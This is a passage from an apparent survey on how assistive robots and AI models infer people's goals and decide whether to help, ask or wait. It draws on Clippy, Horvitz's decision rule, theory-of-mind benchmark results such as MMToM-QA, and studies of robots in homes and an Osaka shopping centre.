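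A different component interrupted people. Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project* that the Office team used a relatively simple set of rules to bring up the character with tips, and that the researchers worried this would distract users. Under the most notorious rule, when someone began a Word document with "Dear", a name and the return key, the Assistant remarked that the user seemed to be writing a letter. In the memoir *Hardcore Software*, Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, calls this "really the mistake". Users who accepted its help got a complicated series of options, most of which they never used.

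Early testers praised Clippy more often than its later reputation would suggest. By 1998, however, Microsoft was asking the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass for evidence that it could be improved. Nass recalls in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that users hated it. Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP would come with the Assistant switched off.

In 2003, Stanford student Luke Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different characters for the thesis *Why People Hate the Paperclip*. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reports that Swartz identified the unrequested letter-writing help as the main fault. Swartz concluded that such a character should leave users feeling in control. Some users found the paperclip helpful or entertaining.

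The people involved disagreed about why it failed. Sinofsky writes that the Microsoft researcher behind the Bayesian methods later blamed Office for using too little of them. Sinofsky himself thinks the technology of the time was not good enough, because Office had too many commands for a program to guess well when to step in. Microsoft never released the full version, so users' experience could not show who was right.

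The letter rule usually inferred the goal correctly. Someone who types "Dear" and a name is very probably writing a letter, but most people can do that without help. Similarly, a robot may be certain that a person wants the scissors and still be wrong to fetch them, because the person may not need help.

### When to act, ask or wait

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out how a program should choose between helping, asking and doing nothing. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated from its wording how likely the user was to want to arrange a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut opened the calendar, asked first, or waited.

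The rule starts with the value of each outcome to the person. Let G mean that the person has the goal in question and A that the robot acts on it, with ¬ for "not". If p is the probability of G given what the robot has observed, the expected value of each choice is:

EU(act) = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G)

EU(wait) = p × u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A, ¬G)

Here u is the value of an outcome, so u(A, ¬G) is the value of unwanted help. The robot should act when the first sum is larger. Only the differences between acting and waiting matter, so the value of waiting can be set to zero in both cases. Call the benefit of right help B and the loss from wrong help L. Acting is then worth p × B − (1 − p) × L, which is greater than zero when:

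p > L / (B + L)

Suppose that right help scores 10 and wrong help scores −15. These figures are invented, but an unwanted interruption by a large machine plausibly does more harm than a saved trip to the drawer does good. The robot should then act when the probability that its help is right is above 15 / 25, or 0.6, and otherwise wait.

Now suppose that the robot can ask a question at a cost of 2 and that the person answers truthfully. If the answer is yes, the robot helps, and the person gains 10 minus the 2 for the question. If it is no, the robot leaves them alone, and they lose only the 2. Asking is therefore worth:

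EU(ask) = p × B − c = 10p − 2

where c is the cost of the question. This is better than waiting when p is above c / B, which is 0.2. Acting at once is worth 25p − 15, and it beats asking only when p is above 1 − c / L, or about 0.87. The robot should wait below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.87, and act without asking above that. The table gives the expected value of each choice at four probabilities.

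| Probability that the person wants the help | Wait | Ask first | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −1 | −12.5 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 | −2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 7.5 | 8.75 |

Asking replaces guessing on both sides of the old threshold. A robot that could not ask would do nothing at a probability of 0.5, often leaving the person without help they wanted, and would act at 0.8, where it would be wrong one time in five. In the earlier kitchen example, the robot gave the corkscrew a probability of 0.82 when the person opened the drawer, so by this rule it should ask about the corkscrew before acting.

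How often the robot should ask depends heavily on the penalty assigned to each question. If the penalty rises from 2 to 4, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.73. At 6 the range disappears, and the robot again chooses between acting and waiting at 0.6. A person who has already answered several questions will probably find the next one more annoying, so Xie and colleagues had good reason to plan a limit on how often their robot could ask.

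The answers also have to be reliable. If the robot misunderstands one answer in ten, it will sometimes withhold wanted help and sometimes give help the person has just refused. With the original cost of 2, asking is then worthwhile only between about 0.33 and 0.79. The robot therefore has less reason to ask when its speech recognition is poor or the user tends to say yes out of politeness.

Horvitz allows the values to change with the situation. Unwanted help is worse when someone is concentrating hard, which raises the threshold for acting, and missing help is worse when they are in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut's users spent longer reading long messages before they turned to the calendar, so the program also waited longer to offer help when a message was long.

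LookOut also did less when it was less sure. If it could not identify the day of a proposed meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. Similarly, a robot that is unsure whether a person wants the scissors or the tape could open the drawer that contains both.

The calculation above assumes that the robot decides only once. During a search, the robot can often get more evidence just by waiting, because the person will soon open another drawer or find the object. A robot at 0.25 might therefore do better to watch for a few more seconds than to ask immediately. But when there are several candidates, a refusal is more useful than the formula assumes, because "no, not the corkscrew" makes the mug and the milk more likely.

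### A robot that asks where its partner has looked

Some questions are useful even when the robot already knows the target. In *Enhancing Human-Robot Collaborative Object Search through Human Behavior Observation and Dialog* (Ishii, Miura and Hayashi, 2023), a person and a robot look for the same three objects in an unfamiliar space, and the robot tries to avoid tables the person has searched or is about to search.

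The robot often loses sight of the person. When they reappear, it estimates how long each route they could have taken would last, counting walking time and ten seconds of looking at each table. It keeps the routes that are within 20 per cent of the time the person was gone. For example, if they were gone for 40 seconds, a 52-second route past three tables is ruled out, but a 38-second route past two tables and a 42-second route past two others fit equally well. The robot cannot tell which pair of tables the person searched, so it asks.

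If one route fits clearly better than the others, the robot points to it and asks whether the person searched there. Otherwise it asks where they searched. It also predicts where the person will go in the next ten seconds, assuming they prefer nearby places. If several places are about equally close, it asks about their plans. People answered by pointing or pressing a yes or no button, which avoids the burden of speech that Shneiderman warned about.

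Eleven people, nine men and two women, tried this in virtual reality with a simulated robot. Each person searched twice in each of three conditions: the robot ignored the person's behaviour, used its estimates and predictions without asking, or used them and asked when these were ambiguous.

Estimating and predicting the person's search significantly reduced both duplicated searching and total time. Adding questions made no statistically significant difference to either. With questions, the duplicated area was slightly smaller, but the search took longer, partly because the robot had to move within four metres of the person before it could speak, which took 15.6 seconds on average.

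With 11 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. A robot that could call across the room would also have saved much of that time. Results seemed to vary less between searches when the robot asked questions, perhaps because it made fewer unlucky guesses. Only the robot could ask questions, however. One person searched an area the robot had already covered, which they might have avoided if they could have asked.

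The rule for asking probably contributed as well. The robot asked whenever more than one possibility remained, without weighing the usefulness of the answer against the trouble of asking. If both possible routes meant searching the same table next, the answer would have changed nothing. With Horvitz's approach, the robot would not have asked in such cases.

### Finding things on request

A robot can also leave the goal entirely to the person and prepare before the person asks. Ayub, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn of the University of Waterloo proposed this in *Where Is My Phone?* (2023) for people who often mislay things, including people with dementia. The user chooses which objects the robot should track. The robot recognises them through its camera and records when and where it sees them. When the user later enters the name of a lost object, the robot reports the last sighting.

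The person tells this robot what they want to find, so it does not have to recognise a search or guess its target, but it must have seen the object beforehand. It cannot help with an object that nobody told it to track, and its last sighting is out of date if someone has since carried the glasses to another room in a pocket. It also has to watch the home continuously to answer occasional requests, so leaving the goal to the person does not necessarily reduce how much the robot observes.

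### People who cannot say, or do not ask

Requests and questions both work only if the person can put the goal into words. Someone who has lost words after a stroke may know which object they want but be unable to name it. A person with dementia may open a cupboard and forget what they came for. Some of these people can still answer a yes-or-no question when they can't answer an open one. The robot then has to name the object itself, which it can do only by inferring what they might want.

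Others could ask for help but do not. In the survey by Korchut and colleagues, 54 per cent of carers and 67 per cent of medical staff wanted the robot to remind patients about meals and drinks, compared with about 25 per cent of the patients. Korchut and colleagues suggest that accepting such help can feel like admitting defeat. If so, a robot that waits for requests may give the least help to some of the people who need it most. But the patients may have judged their own needs better than the carers did.

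A truthful answer can also mislead the robot when the person is wrong about the facts. In the earlier example, an adult struggles to open a box without knowing that someone has moved the toy to another one. If the robot asked "Do you want this box open?", the adult would say yes and then find the box empty. The robot should ask about the toy instead, but to choose that question it has to know what the adult believes is in the box.

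A robot that asks must also decide when someone might need help. If a person needs help 5 per cent of the time, a robot that asked at random moments would lose an average of 1.5 per question, using the values above, because 19 out of 20 questions would be pointless interruptions. Asking becomes worthwhile when the chance that the person needs help reaches 20 per cent. To get there, the robot needs a cue that is nearly five times as likely when the person needs help as when they do not.

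## How accurately current models infer what a person is looking for

A robot must identify the scissors as a likely target before it can ask "Are you looking for the scissors?" Supporters of inverse planning and supporters of learned patterns disagree about whether doing this well requires an explicit record of what the person has seen and believes.

Researchers have compared both kinds of system on MMToM-QA (multimodal theory of mind question answering), a set of questions about simulated searches. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others want and believe, and "multimodal" means that the questions come with both video and text.

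### 600 questions about 134 searches

Jin and colleagues built the test in 2024 with a household simulator. In each of the 134 videos, a planning program controls a person who is looking for an everyday object in a flat. The average flat has 16 containers and surfaces and 26 objects, and the average video shows 36 actions, such as walking to a cabinet or opening it. An accompanying text lists what is in the rooms and containers and what the person has done so far. Some details, such as which way the person is heading, appear only in the video.

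Half of the 600 questions are about beliefs. For example, if Jennifer wants a cupcake and is about to open a cabinet, does she think there is a cupcake inside? The other half are about goals and offer a choice of two objects. There are four types of goal question, with 75 questions each:

- Goal with a true belief: James looks in the fridge, which contains apples, and later walks to a cabinet that contains both wine and apples. He probably wants the wine, because he has already left two apples behind.
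- Goal with a false belief: Mark walks to a cabinet that contains a water glass, but the question states that he thinks there is no water glass in it. He probably wants the other object on offer, a cupcake, although the cabinet does not contain one.
- Goal after a change of belief: Mary opens a cabinet that contains a bag of chips and closes it without taking anything. She probably wants a condiment bottle, which she has not seen yet.
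- Goal that depends on future actions: William closes one cabinet and walks towards another. He probably wants a dish bowl, because there is one in the dishwasher further along in the same direction.

The correct answers come from a program with access to the simulated person's planning method. The program tracks which goals and beliefs still fit the person's actions. Each question pairs a possibility that still fits with one the program has ruled out.

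### People and models in 2024

Jin and colleagues gave 120 of the questions to 180 people, who were right 93 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4V, then one of the strongest vision-language models, was right 44 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers' own system, BIP-ALM, combined inverse planning with a much smaller language model, Llama 2, and reached 77 per cent.

| Questions | People | GPT-4V | BIP-ALM |
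|---|---|---|---|
| Goal with a true belief | 90% | 56% | 63% |
| Goal with a false belief | 92% | 27% | 77% |
| Goal after a change of belief | 83% | 4% | 72% |
| Goal that depends on future actions | 89% | 52% | 80% |
| All belief questions | 98% | 55% | 80% |
| All questions | 93% | 44% | 77% |

BIP-ALM turns the text and video into a list of facts, such as "an apple is in the fridge." At each step, it also lists the places where the person could still expect to find the object. The language model then estimates how likely the person's next action would be if each of the two answers were true.

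BIP-ALM had two advantages over GPT-4V. Its language model was trained on 1,000 other searches by the same kind of simulated person, with the true goals and beliefs supplied. Without this training, BIP-ALM scored 60 per cent. It also received the exact outlines of objects and the person's exact posture from the simulator, whereas a robot would have to work these out from camera images.

Jin and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which three volunteers controlled the simulated person in two new flats. BIP-ALM again scored 77 per cent, and GPT-4V scored 49 per cent. This suggests that BIP-ALM had learned more than the habits of one planning program, although the flats were still simulated and the researchers set the volunteers' goals.

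### The object in the cabinet

GPT-4V correctly answered only 3 of the 75 questions like Mary's. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so the model must have been making the same mistake almost every time. Jin and colleagues suspect that it treated only the objects in the container the person had opened as possible goals.

The other results support this explanation. GPT-4, which received only the text, scored 3 per cent on these questions. But when GPT-4V received only the video, without the list of each container's contents, it scored 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. So GPT-4V made the mistake consistently only when it had been told what was in the cabinet.

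A robot that reasoned this way would bring Mary the chips she had just looked at and left. But leaving them is evidence that she does not want them, as in the corkscrew example.

BIP-ALM usually got these questions right, but not always with much confidence. In one example, Karen opens an oven containing a plate, then closes it, and the model must choose whether she wants a plate or a salmon. BIP-ALM calculated that her actions were 1.32 times as likely if she wanted the salmon. If both objects were equally probable initially, the salmon is now only 57 per cent probable. The test counts this answer as fully correct, but under the decision rule in the previous section, a robot with this estimate should ask before fetching anything.

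### Newer models asked directly

Three papers have since tested newer models. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) and *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used only the text. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added information from the video in written form. The table shows how often each model was right when the researchers simply asked it the questions.

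| Model | Text only | Text and information from the video |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B, an open model | 64% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | – | 74% |
| People, in the 2024 study | 83% | 93% |

All of these models did worse than people who had the same kind of information. They date from spring 2026 or earlier, so later models may do better.

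The wording of the request also affects a model's score. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to assume that each answer was true and look for contradictions, its score rose from 49 to 63 per cent. A single low score is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do a task.

Current models are mainly weak at inferring a person's goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93 per cent of the questions about beliefs correctly but only 52 per cent of those about goals, which is little better than guessing.

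### Keeping a record of what the person has seen

Models do much better when a separate program records what the person has seen. Yi and colleagues had a language model translate each story into a list of objects, places and actions. A conventional program then carried out the actions one by one, rejected any that were impossible, and noted which objects the person had seen. The language model used this record to answer the question.

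With this method, the score of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rose from 61 to 88 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the goal questions rose from 52 to 89 per cent. GPT-4o scored 77 per cent with the translated list but without the program that checks and updates it, so both steps helped.

Yi and colleagues conclude that the test mostly measures whether a model can read a long story and keep track of what changes, and that it requires little reasoning about beliefs. That distinction may be too sharp for a robot, because what a person believes during a search depends largely on what they have seen, which the program records. The results therefore support keeping an explicit record of the person's observations, even if a general language model can do the rest.

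The record does not prevent every mistake. In one case, it correctly showed that Karen had seen chips in the microwave and left them there, but GPT-4o still concluded that she was looking for chips. GPT-4V made similar mistakes in 2024 with objects that people had seen and left in place.

*AutoToM* (2025) describes a method that stays closer to inverse planning. A language model proposes goals and beliefs and estimates how well each explains the person's behaviour. If the result is too uncertain, the system adds another factor, such as a belief, or considers earlier actions. With GPT-4o, it scored 83 per cent. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it scored 80 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash but only 51 to 55 per cent with three small models, so the method still depends on a capable language model.

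### UserHarness and its rules

Qian and colleagues' system, UserHarness, has the highest scores. It goes through the story step by step and separates what is true in the flat, what the person could observe, what they therefore believe, and what they do next. If something changes without the person seeing it, the system leaves their belief unchanged. If the person looks in a container and keeps searching, the system infers that the target object was not there.

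The system then checks both answers against this record and rejects the one that conflicts with it. For James, it would reject the apple because he saw apples and kept searching. A language model helps interpret the story and check the reasoning, but it cannot freely override the result. When the researchers let it, average accuracy over five tests fell because many of the conclusions it rejected were correct.

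On MMToM-QA alone, UserHarness scored 97 per cent with the small model Llama 3.1 8B and 98.5 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both scores are higher than those of people who had the text and the video, although UserHarness used only the text.

Most of this accuracy comes from the rules. The language model Qwen3-32B scored 37.5 per cent when asked directly, the rules alone scored 91 per cent, and the two together scored 98 per cent. Qian and colleagues refined the rules using the test questions, but not the answers, and they acknowledge that the rules may exploit regularities in the test. On BigToM, a test with more varied stories, the rules alone scored only 7 per cent.

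The design of MMToM-QA makes such regularities likely. In questions like James's and Mary's, the right answer is always the object the person has not yet seen. In questions like Mark's, it is the object the person is not said to have ruled out. When Jin and colleagues showed GPT-4 two worked examples, its score on questions like Mark's rose from 43 to 100 per cent, while its score on questions like Mary's stayed near zero. GPT-4 had probably picked up a pattern in the wording, since better reasoning about goals should have helped with both.

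William had already seen a wine glass in the first cabinet and left it there, so a program can choose the dish bowl without knowing where he is heading. The question should require the video, because the answer is supposed to depend on his direction. Questions of this type still caused most of UserHarness's remaining errors.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, judged MMToM-QA more favourably. They had a language model suggest simple rules for answering eight such tests without real reasoning, then measured how well the rules worked. They found serious shortcuts in four of the tests, but not in MMToM-QA. Both findings can be true, because Zhong and colleagues looked for simple rules, such as always choosing the longer answer, whereas UserHarness's rules process the whole story.

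The simulated person sees every object in a room except those in closed containers, so a rule that rejects every object the person has seen works well on the test. The rule would be less reliable in a real kitchen, where people overlook things.

### Training a model to explain behaviour

A model can also learn to make these inferences without a separate program to track the person's beliefs. Zhong and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) by rewarding it when its reasoning led to correct answers. Its score on MMToM-QA rose from 45 to 83 per cent.

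This kind of training requires correct answers, which are hard to get in real homes because nobody can observe what a person wants. Zhang and colleagues' method, MindZero, needs only recordings of behaviour. The model watches part of a recording and proposes several goals with a probability for each. It earns a higher reward when those goals make the observed actions likely. With g₁, g₂ and so on for the proposed goals and q₁, q₂ and so on for the probabilities the model gives them, the reward is:

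R = Σ qᵢ × log[P(actions | gᵢ) × P(gᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

The first sum is high when the model gives most probability to goals that are plausible in advance and explain the actions well. The second part rewards the model for spreading probability over several goals, so it does not settle on one too early.

The corkscrew example shows how the two parts work together. Before the person did anything, the corkscrew, the mug and the milk were equally probable. The chances that someone looking for each object would open the drawer first were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.05, respectively. A model that put all its probability on the corkscrew would get a reward of −1.46, and one that gave all three objects the same probability would get −1.89. The highest possible reward is −1.26, for the probabilities that Bayes' rule gave (0.82, 0.12 and 0.06).

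MindZero trains the model to reach the result of inverse planning without doing the calculation each time. For household tasks, a much larger language model estimates how likely the person's actions are given each proposed goal, and how plausible that goal is. The plausibility estimate keeps the model from proposing that the person wants every object in the flat, which would explain almost any action. But if the larger model misjudges what people do, the smaller one will probably learn the same mistake.

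On MMToM-QA, this training raised the score of Llama 3.2 3B from 35 to 78 per cent. That model is small enough to run on a home computer. The larger Llama 3.1 8B reached 76 per cent. AutoToM scored 54 per cent with the same model and needed about ten times as much computation per question.

MindZero's training questions had the same format as the test questions. Zhang and colleagues built the goal questions by pairing an object the person had seen with one they had not, so a model could do well by learning to choose the unseen object.

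It is hard to tell from a test score whether a trained model keeps track of beliefs. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on stories about who believes what. One small model's accuracy on a test of such stories rose from 41 to 79 per cent, but its written answers became 88 per cent shorter and contained little meaningful reasoning.

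So a system can do fairly well on MMToM-QA without explicitly modeling beliefs at run time, if it has trained on similar searches. Large general models without such training have not reached that level so far. MindZero also makes the two views less distinct, because it is a learned system whose training signal comes from inverse planning.

### From answering questions to helping

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether these inferences were useful. A simulated person set the table, prepared food, or put things in the fridge or dishwasher, while a helper tried to work out the task and fetch the right objects. Unlike in MMToM-QA, the helper had to propose the goals itself and revise them after every step. Its actions also changed what the person still had to do.

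The table compares each model's score on MMToM-QA with how much it sped up the household tasks. A speed-up of 19 per cent means the task took about 16 per cent less time than when the person worked alone. Zhang and colleagues trained the MindZero models separately for the questions and for the household tasks.

| Model | Correct answers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without MindZero | 43% | 2% |
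| Qwen3-235B | 55% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 18% |
| MindZero with Qwen3-4B | 73% | 19% |
| MindZero with Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 17% |
| MindZero with Llama 3.2 3B | 78% | 4% |

The MindZero model that scored highest on the questions gave the least help. It could choose between two answers, but at first it could not list possible goals in the required form. Zhang and colleagues taught it to do this with examples from another model, and they suspect it also learned that model's poor guesses.

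A helper also needs stable guesses. In a simpler grid world, where a person moves coloured blocks together, Gemini 3 Flash answered 68 per cent of two-choice questions correctly but did not speed the person up. Its guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked up a block.

MindZero helped more when it considered several goals at once. With Qwen3-4B, the household speed-up fell from 19 to 10 per cent when MindZero proposed only the most likely goal, and to 5 per cent without the part of the reward that spreads probability across goals.

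Twelve students then took the person's place and did four of the household tasks through a computer interface. MindZero with Qwen3-4B sped them up by 20 per cent on average, compared with 3 per cent for the same model without the training. Gemini 3 Flash sped them up by 23 per cent, but its difference from MindZero was not statistically significant. In one task, the untrained model's help increased the average number of steps from 47 to 58, while MindZero's reduced it to 44.

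This is the best evidence here that goal inference can help real people, but the conditions were favourable. The model's instructions listed five tasks the person might be doing, 11 kinds of object and five places to put them. The simulator also gave it an exact record of the person's actions. The model did not have to infer that someone searching a drawer wanted scissors that nobody had mentioned.

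### What a correct answer leaves open

The questions in MMToM-QA are much easier than a robot's task because they limit the choice to two objects. When Mary closes the cabinet with the chips, the only answer choices are chips and a condiment bottle. But the flat also contains a wine glass, a dish bowl, a cupcake and a salmon, and she has not yet seen those either. A robot that correctly ruled out the chips would still have five kinds of object to choose from and, without other evidence, would pick the right one only one time in five.

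In a real home, the circumstances often provide that other evidence. *MindPower* (2025) includes cases in which someone puts a carrot on a cutting board and then starts searching, which suggests they want a knife. In MMToM-QA, the person starts looking for an object without doing anything related first, so the test does not measure how well a system uses what happened before the search.

A robot would also rarely have a complete written list of what is in every cupboard. When people answered the questions from the video alone, their accuracy fell to 69 per cent, and BIP-ALM's fell to 61 per cent. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) reports 38 per cent for a small vision-language model under these conditions, and 66 per cent after the researchers adjusted its internal activity as it answered. The adjusted model's score is close to the human one, but both the model and people would be wrong about one time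 in three with only two objects to choose from.

A correct inference does not guarantee useful help. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tested language models on household and scheduling tasks in which people had different information. The models sometimes correctly inferred what another person believed but still failed the task, because they did not use the belief in their plan or the plan did not work. In other cases, a model completed the task despite getting the belief wrong.

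The MMToM-QA videos, like the recordings that Xie and colleagues used, show only people who are searching, and both answer choices for every goal question name an object. The test therefore does not measure whether a system would recognise that someone needs nothing.

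## Behaviour that looks like searching or failing but means something else

Someone who opens three kitchen drawers and takes nothing may be looking for the scissors or checking what to buy. If both explanations fit the behaviour equally well, observing it doesn't help a robot using Bayes' rule tell them apart.

Researchers who want robots to ask people about their goals can cite this ambiguity as a reason not to rely on inference. Those who favour inference can reply that the ambiguity seldom lasts, because the robot also sees what happens before and afterwards. The person planning to go shopping, for example, will soon write something on a list. How well a robot can infer a goal from cues therefore depends on whether another observation would distinguish between the explanations, and whether the robot can make it in time.

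### Moving about without searching

Some studies of dementia sort people's paths into four types, which *TraMiner* attributes to Martino-Saltzman. A direct path leads from one place to another. Pacing means going back and forth between two places at least three times in a row, and lapping means circling at least twice among three or more places. A random path crosses many places, generally more than four, and changes direction several times.

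A person might pace, lap or move randomly while searching a kitchen or while cooking dinner. *TraMiner* notes that cognitively healthy people do all three at home during ordinary activities. Laying a table, for instance, involves pacing between the table and the cupboard. What the person carries usually shows whether they are searching, since someone laying a table takes plates one way and returns empty-handed.

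Browsing is harder to recognise. Someone choosing a book to read takes books from the shelf, looks at them and puts them back, much as someone looking for a particular book would. The time spent on each book may help the robot tell the two apart, because a searcher needs only a glance at the cover to reject a book, whereas a browser may read a page or two.

A robot can also cause the behaviour it is trying to detect. Kanda (神田), in the Japanese project report *ロボットによる街角の情報環境の構築*, describes trials in an Osaka shopping centre where some people came up to a robot, some stopped and watched from a distance, some slowed down to look, and the rest took no notice. People who are lost also slow down and stop, so a robot could check whether the person had done so before the robot came into view.

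### Looking for a different object

Even when a person is searching, the robot may misjudge which object they want. For example, it may confuse scissors and tape because people look for them in the same places. An unopened parcel on the table suggests the person wants scissors, and a newly wrapped present suggests tape.

One of the robots in Osaka made a similar mistake about a location. It correctly inferred that a visitor wanted the car park and gave directions to the nearer of two, but the visitor had parked in the other one. Kanda mentions this among the complaints about wrong directions. The robot could have avoided the error by detecting which way the visitor had come in, or by asking.

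A robot can also misjudge what a person needs when the person uses a substitute. Someone who cannot find the scissors may open the parcel with a knife, and the robot may keep looking for scissors that are no longer needed. It can learn more from the state of the parcel than from anything the person does at the drawers.

### When the goal changes

A person looking for scissors may come across batteries, remember the dead remote control and start looking for the remote instead. Many of the models described so far assume that the goal stays the same, so they treat everything the person does as evidence about a single object.

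Suppose the robot is 98 per cent sure that the person wants the scissors, and the only alternative is the remote control. The person then lifts the sofa cushions, which someone looking for the remote control is ten times as likely to do. If the model assumes a fixed goal, the probability that the person wants the scissors falls to 83 per cent. If it allows a 10 per cent chance that the person has switched to the other object since the last action, the probability that they want the remote control rises to 57 per cent.

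This flexibility also makes the robot give up correct conclusions more easily. One odd movement can make it conclude that the person has stopped looking for the scissors when they are still looking. A second action, such as looking behind the television, would show whether the person's goal had really changed.

People can also look for two things at once, such as their keys and phone before leaving the house. If they find the keys first, they keep searching. A robot that assumes each search has only one target will conclude that they didn't want the keys, unless it notices the person putting the keys in a pocket instead of back on the shelf.

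### Attempts that have not really failed

People sometimes repeat an action for practice or play, which can look like repeated failure. Someone learning a knot ties it, unties it and starts again. Undoing a success suggests practice, because someone who only wanted the rope tied would leave the knot alone. A child at play may also knock down a tower that was standing well.

A slow method can look like a string of failures. When the actor in the Leonardo experiment tugged at the combination lock after each number, every tug except the last failed, yet the method was certain to work. After each failed tug, a robot that counted only failures would rate the person as more likely to be stuck. If it also detected that the numbers were rising one at a time, it could predict when the lock would open.

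Refusal is probably the most delicate case. A person who leaves a jumper on the bed may be unable to put it on or may not want to wear it. *Study on the needs of the older adults with dementia in care institutions*, based on observations in Hangzhou, lists five occasions when someone refused a caregiver's help. A system that inferred needs only from unfinished tasks would not distinguish these refusals from a need for more help.

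Infants can make a simple version of this distinction. In *Unwilling Versus Unable*, Behne, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005) had a woman hand toys to infants. Sometimes she was unwilling to give the toy, for example when she teased the child with it, and sometimes she was unable to, for example when she accidentally dropped it. Infants aged 9, 12 and 18 months showed more impatience, such as reaching for the toy or looking away, when she was unwilling. Six-month-olds showed no such difference.

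The infants did not get the toy in either case, so the outcome alone cannot explain the result. The woman was unwilling in several different ways, which makes it less likely that the infants were reacting to one particular movement. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues found a similar difference in chimpanzees, which left the testing area earlier when a human was unwilling to give them food than when the human was unable to.

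The way a person's attempt to dress fails can help a robot tell difficulty from refusal. Reaching for the sleeve, missing and reaching again suggests difficulty, while pushing the jumper away suggests refusal. If the person sits still and does neither, the robot has no evidence for either and should ask rather than guess.

### Faint cues and looks for help

People who need help sometimes show little sign of it. A person who wants a bowl from the top shelf may look up, decide it is too high and walk away. They need help as much as someone who spends half a minute stretching for the bowl, but the robot detects only a glance.

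A robot should not react to every glance or pause. In the earlier example of computer users, people paused three times as often when they needed help as when they did not. At that ratio, if someone needs help in 2 per cent of the episodes a robot observes, a single pause raises the probability only to about 6 per cent. The robot learns more by watching whether the person completes what they had begun. If they put cereal and milk on the table and then leave without a bowl, their glance at the shelf becomes stronger evidence that they were looking for one.

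Looking at a possible helper is a stronger sign of wanting help than looking at an object. The toddlers in Warneken and Tomasello's experiment usually helped before the man looked at them, but a robot that knows less about everyday objects may have to wait until the person looks at it.

In *Using Human Eye Gaze Patterns as Indicators of Need for Assistance from a Socially Assistive Robot*, Kurylo and Wilson (2019) used videos of people managing medication with a robot's support to compare how well several gaze patterns predicted when a person needed assistance. Mutual gaze, when the person and the robot look at each other, was the best predictor. They recommended combining gaze with other cues, such as speech and facial expressions. People also look at robots out of curiosity, as the shoppers in Osaka did, so eye contact with an unfamiliar robot is weaker evidence that someone needs help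 than eye contact with one that has been in the house for a year.

The way a person walks can help distinguish curiosity from a wish to talk. Kanda's group collected 130 paths of people who did or did not intend to speak to someone. Those who wanted to talk headed for a spot slightly in front of the other person. Kanda reports that a program based on this pattern recognised the intention 95.4 per cent of the time, compared with 81 to 86 per cent for older methods. However, the program may miss someone who needs help but keeps their distance because they are too embarrassed to ask.

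### Actions that the sensors miss or invent

All of these distinctions depend on the robot correctly detecting what the person did. A mobile robot developed by Kanda's group tracked about 97 per cent of people three metres away, but only 85 per cent of those ten metres away. It sometimes lost people when someone else walked in front of them. In the shopping centre, trolleys and prams also caused errors, because a tracking system can mistake them for people.

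Tracking errors can make a robot record behaviour that never happened. If two people pass each other and the robot confuses them, it may record one person who keeps turning back, which looks like pacing. If it loses track of someone between two drawers and then treats them as a new person, it records two people who each opened one drawer instead of one person searching. The robot can often correct these errors by comparing people's height or clothing.

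The same robot could also estimate the direction a person faces only to within roughly 30 degrees, for people up to eight metres away. That is enough to tell whether someone is facing the robot, but if the person is two metres from a row of kitchen drawers, an error of 30 degrees covers more than a metre of them.

Missed hand movements matter even more in a search. In the corkscrew example, the probability that the person wanted the corkscrew fell to 19 per cent when they closed the drawer without taking anything, assuming they would overlook it 5 per cent of the time. If the robot also misses 15 per cent of the times someone takes a small object, the probability should fall only to 47 per cent. When the robot sees nothing taken but the person did want the corkscrew, they would already be holding it in about three quarters of cases. The robot would therefore gain more from looking again at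 the hand or into the drawer than from reasoning further about the person's goal.

### A robot that looked for lost shoppers

Since so many activities resemble a search, a robot might do better to look for behaviour that is unusual in a given place. According to Boing Boing (2008), a humanoid robot called Robovie tried this in an Osaka shopping centre in January 2008. It watched a 100-square-metre section through 16 cameras and other sensors, approached people who looked disoriented and asked, "Are you lost?" If they were not, it recommended shops and restaurants.

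Brščić, Ikeda and Kanda (2017), in *Do You Need Help?*, developed a more precise method. They modelled how people typically walk through the building, heading for one intermediate point after another, and used the model to predict where a person would be a few seconds later. Someone on the way to a shop usually turns up close to the predicted place, while someone who doesn't know the way often turns up elsewhere. In the paper, a person's predictability is how closely their actual position matches the predicted one.

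The researchers labelled people who had moved atypically in recorded data, and trained a classifier on their predictability and walking speed. The classifier was right 91 per cent of the time, according to Kanda, while several earlier methods reached 70 per cent at most. In one case, a family left the usual route, stopped in an open area, moved slowly forward and stopped again. The robot went over and gave them directions.

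During 12 hours of trials, the robot spoke to 150 visitors and gave them directions. Of the people it approached, 94 per cent had moved atypically, and 90 per cent of those who answered questions afterwards rated the service as good. One of them had been looking for a furniture shop and found the robot's directions helpful.

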